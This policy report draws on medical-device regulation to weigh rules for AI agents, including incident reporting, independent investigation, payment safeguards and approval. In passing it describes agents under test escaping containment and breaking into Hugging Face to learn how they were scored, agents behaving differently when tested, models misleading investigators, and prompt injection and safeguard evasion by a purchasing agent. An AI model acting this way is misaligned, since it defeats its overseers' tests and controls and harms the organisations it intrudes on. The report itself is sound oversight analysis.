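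An infusion pump has one job, so its maker can list most of the ways it could hurt a patient. This is harder for an AI agent, which may both write software and fill in visa forms. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary software testing struggles with such systems. The same starting point can lead to different actions on each run. Failures often come from the combination of the model, its tools and other agents, so testing each part separately misses them. A goal such as "use tools safely" is also hard to turn into a requirement that someone can check. Of the 262 papers reviewed, 105 mainly concerned how agents behave, and only 14 concerned whether that behaviour stays acceptable over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that a detailed technical standard for agents is some way off. The generality of agents therefore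 tends to delay product rules. It is less of an obstacle to process rules, such as a duty to write and follow a safety plan, because design controls already applied rules of this kind to very different devices.

The Dalkon Shield injured women, and doctors could describe their injuries to senators. The agent intrusions have mostly harmed organisations, and none is known to have injured anyone. Attention tends to grow with the damage, so this is another reason to expect rules for AI agents to come later. However, companies are better than patients at noticing that something has gone wrong. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, while the first Therac-25 patients were told that an overdose was impossible. AI regulators may therefore learn of harm sooner than the FDA did but feel less pressure to act.

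The FDA's strongest power is to refuse permission to sell a product, but that doesn't help if the product does harm during testing, before anyone applies to sell it. The EU's law may have the same gap, since people disagree about whether it covers tests before release. But harm during a test can also serve as an early warning, as the defibrillator demonstration did, because it exposes the problem before customers depend on the product. It also happens on the developer's own computers, where there should be detailed logs. On balance, harm during testing seems to favour earlier rules, provided that lawmakers write them to cover tests.

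Device regulation had to reach thousands of manufacturers, many of them tiny. By contrast, nearly all of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A regulator could reach most of the underlying technology by dealing with the three companies that make these models, which makes early rules more practical. But a few large companies can also lobby more effectively than hundreds of small ones. The product a customer uses may also have several makers. On HubSpot's platform, for example, a business configures its own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model.

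The lack of a dedicated regulator makes late enforcement much more likely in the United States. An FDA investigator can record a violation without the manufacturer's consent, whereas outside evaluators of AI companies work on terms they negotiate. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Still, readers have to accept those conclusions largely on trust. The EU does have a regulator with legal powers, but the FDA's years of dealing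 with Multidata and Baxter show that this does not guarantee prompt action.

Recalling an AI model could be much easier than recalling a medical device, or it could be impossible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in a day, whereas Baxter had two years to remove its pumps from hospitals. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can get all the copies back. Quick withdrawal weakens the case for anticipatory rules on hosted models because it makes waiting for problems safer. The case is considerably stronger for models whose copies can't be recalled, though legislatures may still not act on it.

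Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. The Therac-25's faults were rare, but the machine could not recognise a test. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a common rule of thumb puts its true failure rate below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, so a thousand clean tests would give a limit of 0.3 percent. That calculation assumes the system will behave the same way in use, and it fails if the system recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The concern has some basis, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. If agents do this, approval before release is less informative and regulators depend more on what happens afterwards. That pushes regulation towards reactive rules, even if lawmakers would prefer to act early.

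### What agent developers disclose

Safety practice can also spread without a law. The Air Force demanded that contractors analyse software hazards in about 1977, some 19 years before the FDA's design controls. AI companies have moved faster in some respects. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied were released or gained major new abilities in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, four of them (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, not only of the model inside it.

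The other 26 had none. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, using only public sources and correspondence with developers.

| What they looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer refers to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Programme for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems documented | 9 |
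| No safeguards against harmful actions documented | 9 |
| No results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Way for the user to pause or stop the agent documented | 20 |

Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its entries. The gaps were largest among the tools that businesses use to build their own agents. The makers of these tools tended to treat safety as data security and leave other safeguards to the customer.

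An empty entry does not prove that a company did no testing. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the findings, but only four developers made substantive comments. Device makers have been similarly reticent, disclosing a clinical trial for only 3 percent of authorised AI devices. But the FDA may have seen evidence on those devices that the public did not, whereas no American regulator had a right to see any evidence for most agents in 2025.

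The survey's cutoff was 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, so it is a good record of what companies chose to disclose before a state required more. A few large developers disclosed far more than the rest. Frank Houston of the FDA suspected a similar gap among makers of device software in the early 1990s. SB 53 will not necessarily close the gap, because it applies to developers of frontier models, who were already disclosing the most.

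### Reactive or already anticipatory?

The best argument that agent rules will be reactive is that no law in force clearly specified how OpenAI should contain its agents during a test, or clearly required it to report that they had escaped. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill. Any rule on containment that governments adopt now will come after several break-ins. Section 524B, the closest device precedent for acting without an injured patient, came 15 years after the first demonstration and might not have passed without a wave of attacks on hospitals. Most of the differences between agents and devices also make delay more likely.

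The timing of AI laws supports the opposing case. The EU and California required companies to report serious incidents before any AI agent was known to have caused one. California also required large developers to follow their own published safety plans. The catastrophes that SB 53 describes have not happened, so it is an anticipatory rule by the usual definition. Congress passed nothing comparable for devices until people had died. Even if the EU and California laws do not cover the Hugging Face break-in, they were passed before any of the disasters they were written to address had occurred.

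Both arguments can be right, because they concern different harms. A containment rule adopted now would come after break-ins but before deaths, just as the 1938 Act came after the elixir deaths but before thalidomide. The device record has already proved a poor guide to the timing of rules on reporting and safety plans, but a better one for containment.

The clearest warning from device history is that enforcement can be slow. Multidata and Baxter were subject to binding rules throughout, yet the government took ten years to impose serious consequences on Multidata and six on Baxter. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could be the first real test of enforcement for AI agents. If the Commission penalises a company within a year or two over a test in which nobody was injured, it will have acted sooner than the FDA did in either case. If it decides that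 the law does not cover such tests, or is still exchanging letters with the companies in 2030, an early rule will have made little difference.

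## Measures that could work before serious harm

AI agents have broken into several companies' systems, but nobody has reported an injury from these intrusions, so governments can still act before the worst kinds of harm. Their options range from collecting reports of small failures to approving models before release.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from a research group on AI governance, recommended in September 2026 that governments require developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing or internal use. Suppose an agent under test escapes onto the internet, reaches a hospital's server and is stopped only because it lacks a password. California's law would probably not require a report, because the agent injured nobody. But the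 developer would have learned that its containment had failed, and other developers might have the same weakness.

Device manufacturers have had a similar duty to report dangerous malfunctions since 1984.

Internal use matters because companies work with their most advanced models for weeks or months before any public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had it available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

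Developers can report only what they notice. In the 1980s, most device problems in hospitals never reached manufacturers' central files, and in July 2026 it was Hugging Face that detected OpenAI's agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting to cover every company involved in supplying and running an agent. Their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University responds to New York's law, which covers models trained with a great deal of computing power. They would instead consider how independently an agent works, what tools it has and where people use it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what others do with the model. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that could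 adapt its strategy as it spread.

Members of the public could report too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, suggests giving users an easy way to complain to developers, and possibly appointing an ombudsman to record harm. But an outsider may not know whose agent caused the trouble. Hugging Face did not know when it first described the break-in, which supports GovAI's recommendation to make agents easier to trace to whoever runs them.

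Reports can easily overwhelm a regulator, as the FDA has found. One supporter of a federal AI incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would make reporting mandatory only for grave events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, with a third channel for the public.

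A purely voluntary channel for near misses would repeat the problem of July 2026, because OpenAI could again argue that it had no duty to report. It seems better to require a full report when an agent enters someone else's system or evades its monitors, and a periodic count of everything else. If developers had 20,000 incidents a year and an official spent an hour on each, the work would occupy about 12 people, a third of the EU's evaluation unit. If 200 of those incidents needed full reports and each report took 40 hours to examine, five people could do the work. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that staffing needs depend more on how a reportable event is defined than on the total number of incidents.

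Frontier Model Forum (2026), a body that represents large AI developers, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary exchanges, such as briefing an agency on early test results. Slides on NIST's website describe the industry's worry that rules could accidentally turn such an exchange into a reportable event, and that deadlines could be too short for proper analysis. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's code of practice, deals with the deadline problem fairly well.

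### Why a company might stay silent

A company that reports a failure also gives plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence against it. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million in lawsuits over a break-in by its agent if the facts come out. If it stays silent and someone else discovers the break-in, it pays that amount plus a $1 million fine, the most California can seek for one violation. Suppose also that legal protection for companies that report promptly would reduce the $10 million to $3 million.

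| Chance that someone else finds out | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting without protection | Cost of reporting with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1.1 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| 50 percent | $5.5 million | $10 million | $3 million |

In the first row, staying silent costs the developer less than reporting, even with the protection. Changing that through fines alone would take a penalty of more than $90 million. In the second row, the protection makes reporting cheaper. Protection for developers therefore works better if users and victims can report as well, because their reports raise the chance of discovery. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, both of which may favour reporting.

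GovAI recommends testing this kind of protection, known as a safe harbour, in pilot schemes. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The danger is that a reckless company could escape the consequences of its conduct by reporting it. A narrower version would bar others from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. This would protect candid reporting without excusing the conduct, but it would reassure companies less.

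### Independent investigation

A developer's first report rarely explains why an event happened. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan repairs, which someone would then check. GovAI also proposes sharing investigators' lessons with the whole industry. The EU's current rules don't routinely require developers to share them.

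Official investigations help explain accidents. An IAEA team published an explanation of the Panama overdoses within the year, but nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Sharing lessons also helps. Frank Borger understood why his Therac-20 was blowing fuses only after he heard about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler.

The developer of an AI agent would have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions, a record of every tool it used and any alerts from its monitors. Saving the version is important because the developer may replace it within months. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, have incentives to mislead investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to prevent this. Investigators should therefore rely on logs that the agent cannot alter, and treat its explanation as a lead to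 check.

The United States already has a model for such a body in the National Transportation Safety Board, which has analysed crashes of self-driving cars, according to a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). CSET proposes an independent agency for AI. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further by letting the government require improvements from every relevant AI provider, not just the one that had the incident. But its regime covers incidents after deployment, so it might well miss a break-in during a test.

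Developers can reasonably object that outside investigators would see trade secrets and that a detailed report could teach others how to repeat an attack. An agency could share the dangerous details privately with other developers and publish the rest after they had made repairs. This would still be a large improvement on the July investigation, in which OpenAI kept the final say over what METR and Redwood Research published. Arnold and Llerena (2026) similarly argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in showed a need for better duties to share information.

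### An agent with permission to pay

Reports and investigations help only after something has gone wrong. A duty at the design stage would require developers to look for hazards beforehand and add safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves. Bloomberg Government describes a minor case of such misbehavior, in which an agent bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices.

Suppose a company lets an agent order office supplies. The analysis can follow the newer method that starts from the commands a system can give:

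1. List the commands that could cause harm. The main one here is "pay".
2. Ask when that command would be dangerous.
3. Assume that the model gives it at exactly that moment, whatever the reason.
4. Add a safeguard that the agent cannot change.
5. Test the safeguard by giving the dangerous command on purpose.

| Dangerous payment | How it could happen | Safeguard in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
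| One that nobody requested | The user asks only for a price. | The agent can look up prices but has no payment key until the user approves an order. |
| To a fraudster | A web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. | The service pays only suppliers on a list that the agent cannot edit. |
| For ten times the right amount | The agent orders 200 boxes instead of 20. | The service refuses any payment above $300. |
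| Twice for one order | The connection fails and the agent tries again. | Each order has a number, and the service pays each number once. |
| In many small parts | The service blocks a large payment, so the agent splits it. | The service refuses to pay more than $500 a day in total. |

A safeguard like the daily limit is useful because it caps spending however often the model makes mistakes. If the company checks its account every seven days, the agent can spend at most $3,500 between checks. Without a daily limit, an agent could spend $30,000 in an hour by making 100 payments of $300, each within the $300 payment limit.

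A second AI model that checks the first is a much weaker safeguard if both make similar mistakes, as two copies of the same model are likely to do. Suppose the agent accepts one fraudulent invoice in 100, and the checker also misses one in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, one fraudulent invoice in 10,000 would get past both. If the checker instead missed half of the invoices that fooled the agent, one in 200 would get past both, which is 50 times as many. AECL's reassuringly small probabilities for the Therac-25 similarly left out software errors, which were the errors most likely to matter.

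An agent might get around the payment service, for example by using a credit card number saved elsewhere on the computer. The July break-in makes this a realistic concern. The analysis therefore also has to cover everything the agent can reach, and the company should keep other payment details away from the agent. Asking the user to approve every purchase wouldn't solve the problem, because people who approve dozens of routine orders soon stop reading them.

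Payments are an unusually easy case because money comes in units and payment services can already limit it. There is no equivalent of a $500 limit for an email or a piece of code. Developers of general agents also cannot list everything their customers will do, but they can analyse each tool they give the agent and require stronger safeguards for actions that nobody can undo. As design controls did for medical devices, the law could require the analysis and the tests without prescribing a particular limit. Such a rule would miss some hazards, especially those that arise from combinations of tools, but it would have required developers to consider what an agent might do when a user wants only the price of eggs.

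### Limits on change, with dates and staff

The supplies agent may change after its developer tests it. The developer can replace the underlying model, the customer can connect new tools, and the agent may store information that affects its later decisions. A change control plan would specify in advance which changes are acceptable. It might allow a new model that performs at least as well as the original on 1,000 test orders, including attempted frauds, but require a new review before anyone raised the daily limit or let the agent make bank transfers.

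The FDA's plans for AI devices are too recent to show whether they prevent injuries. The evidence for the problem they address is stronger, since most of the software recalls the FDA analysed in the 1990s involved a fault introduced during a later change. With AI agents, the company that changes the model is often not the one that chose the tools, so each has to tell the other about its changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers and the companies that use their models document and share the changes they plan or can foresee.

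A plan could keep up with fast-changing models because it lets a company make changes without waiting for a regulator. It can also keep the agent's permissions fixed while the model improves. Tests are the weaker part, since an agent may recognise them and behave differently, but the payment limits would still apply if it did.

A rule also needs a date on which enforcement starts. The FDA's grace periods for design controls and device security both ended on schedule. Legislators could write this date into a law on AI agents, so that an agency could not extend the delay indefinitely. A deadline alone would not have produced the performance standards that the FDA never wrote, because the agency lacked the staff to write them.

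Ada Lovelace Institute researchers argue that an AI regulator needs funding comparable to that of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had over 1,000 staff, and the British nuclear regulator, which had around 700. The EU's evaluation unit started enforcement with 36 staff. An AI regulator will probably need more than 36 people, but it may not need 1,000, because aviation and nuclear regulators do many other jobs and far fewer companies develop frontier models than operate aircraft.

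It also needs the power to stop people from using an agent. The institute would compel developers, the companies that use their models and the platforms that host them to restrict, suspend or retire a model that is causing harm. Baxter's pumps show how dependence on a product can make a regulator hesitate to use such a power. With agents, a regulator could take a milder step, such as ordering a company to remove an agent's ability to pay while leaving it able to search for supplies. Nobody could reliably impose such limits on a model whose weights are already public.

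### Approval before release

An approval system would go further than any of these measures. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for one modelled on the FDA's in October 2026. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that show it is safe. US regulators already approve new drugs and aircraft designs this way.

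After a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended requiring approval for each of the general-purpose models behind many AI products. In high-risk fields, it would also require a second approval for products built on them. Its main argument is that approval makes the developer prove safety instead of leaving the government to prove danger. It considers these models at least as complex and novel as Class III medical devices, and potentially as dangerous.

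The institute also worries that only the largest companies might be able to afford compliance. It points out that the FDA mostly judges whether a device is safe and effective for a narrow purpose, which a general model does not have. It adds that regulators would depend on the industry's own experts, who have an interest in the result.

AI Now Institute researchers agree that approval is the strongest point at which to intervene, because a company that needs permission to sell has a strong reason to cooperate. They found that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on sale. But they endorse neither a new agency nor an "FDA for AI". In their view, approval suits finished applications best, because nobody can list a general model's possible harms in advance. They also value proof that a product works, which safety debates tend to neglect. Drug companies had to provide that proof,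 and the requirement produced much of what doctors now know about drugs. The researchers warn about the FDA's funding, because the agency relies partly on fees from the companies it reviews and has to account to them for its budget.

The case of the payment agent supports AI Now's preference for reviewing applications. A reviewer could check the agent's limits and supplier list in detail, whereas someone reviewing only the model would have to imagine every tool a customer might connect. But neither kind of review would necessarily have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test before one of the models involved was released. "Certified Safe" favours approval before training as well, partly to stop thieves from stealing powerful models. Approval at that stage would come early enough, but the regulator would have little to test and would mainly be judging the company's precautions.

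An approval system also depends on who has the authority to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The rule's effectiveness would depend on the centre's staff. The institute adds that there are only about five leading developers, so the government might do the evaluations itself faster than it could build up a private industry of assessors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) describes a body like FINRA as another option. The American brokerage industry regulates itself through FINRA under government supervision. A similar body for AI would supply expertise quickly, but it would also increase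 the dependence on industry that worries the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### What happened when the FDA reviewed less

Medical devices offer some of the best evidence against strict review. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared each type of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that had not moved. If the two groups had been following the same trend before the move, the move probably caused any difference that appeared afterward.

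| Result | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140 percent | Up by 62 percent, but not clearly so in Rogers's preferred comparison |
| New companies | From about 0.1 to 0.7 a year per device type | Up by 72 percent, judging by patents |
| Price of related procedures | Little change | Down by 32 percent |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down by 61 to 71 percent |

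Rogers attributes the surprising improvement in safety in the last column to lawsuits. A company whose Class II device had FDA clearance could often cite that clearance in its defence in court, but it lost this defence when the device moved to Class I. Two further results support the explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more money to lose, and it did not improve after a 2015 change to devices whose makers did not have this defence.

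The study is careful, and the effect on innovation seems large, but the safety results are less certain. The average device type had only about half a serious event a year before the change, and the count relies on adverse event reports, most of which never reached the FDA in the 1980s. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution described the results for moves from Class III to Class II in an earlier version as mixed and somewhat noisy (*Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*). The FDA had also chosen to reclassify device types that it already considered relatively safe.

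Rogers's most relevant finding for AI is that the safety effect of moving a type of device to a lower class depended on how long the type had existed. For moves from Class III to Class II, the estimated effect was harmful for types younger than about 30 years and beneficial for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 63 years. General AI agents have existed for only a few years, and developers are still discovering how they fail. The study is therefore a good argument for relaxing review of old, well-understood products, but it doesn't support skipping review of new ones. It also doesn't show that approval would work for agents, because every device type in it had started out under some form of review.

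### Liability and resilience

Rogers's results suggest that liability is a serious alternative. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has thought of the hazard. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, without blanket protection for developers, would give the other duties in the US framework their force. This view fits the narrow safe harbour described earlier better than a broad one.

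However, liability for harm caused by AI agents would be hard to prove. AI Now points out that a victim has to show who was responsible and that the system caused the harm, and an agent may combine one company's model with another's tools. Liability also deters small companies less, because a firm that would go bankrupt anyway has less to fear from a large judgment. Rogers suggests requiring such firms to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand precautions. That could work well for payment agents, whose losses insurers can measure, but less well for a rare catastrophe whose losses exceed any insurer's funds.

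Another option is to make society better at coping with failures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore think aligning models and restricting access to them cannot be enough, and call resilience the most neglected defence. They would also reform institutions rather than only protect existing ones. They think slowing change can provide valuable time but does harm when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

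*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats resilience as society's capacity to adapt, and as a complement to controls on the models themselves. For the payment agent, resilience would mean that banks can reverse a fraudulent payment and companies notice one quickly. Hugging Face showed resilience when it detected and stopped the July attack on its own. The Panama hospital would also have shown it if its staff had checked the treatment times by hand.

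These examples also show the limits of resilience. Hugging Face had skilled engineers, but a small wiki or a busy hospital may not, and those who pay for protection often didn't create the danger. Still, resilience is the only measure here that helps against an agent whose developer ignores every rule, or against a model that anyone can download. That is a good reason to spend money on defence, but developers should still have to take cheaper precautions.

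### What the device record supports directly

The evidence most clearly supports safeguards that do not depend on the model. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a programming error, but it killed patients only on the Therac-25, which lacked independent protection. Applying this lesson to agents requires some judgement about where to put the safeguard, but much less than applying the other measures does.

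The record also directly supports collecting reports from people other than the manufacturer, since GAO could trace where hospitals' reports had stopped. It supports giving a regulator a point at which it can refuse a product, because the FDA enforced its security requirements for new devices within months but took years to act against products already in hospitals. The evidence on staff and dates is nearly as strong, although it mostly comes from the FDA's difficulties when it had too few people.

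The evidence for near-miss reporting is weaker. The FDA has required reports of dangerous malfunctions for four decades, but nobody has shown how many injuries those reports prevented. Change control plans address a well-documented problem but have almost no results so far.

The case for independent investigation, safe harbours and approval of general models rests mainly on analogy. The Panama investigation is a single case, and the device history in this report includes no test of legal protection for companies that report problems. FDA approval did not stop the Björk-Shiley valve from fracturing, even though reviewers knew what the valve was for, and a general model has no single intended use. Liability has somewhat more support, but its effects have been measured only on mature, low-risk devices, and its use for new agents rests on argument alone. The best example of resilience, Hugging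 Face's response to the July attack, comes from outside the device record, and the Panama hospital shows only the harm that can follow when resilience is missing.
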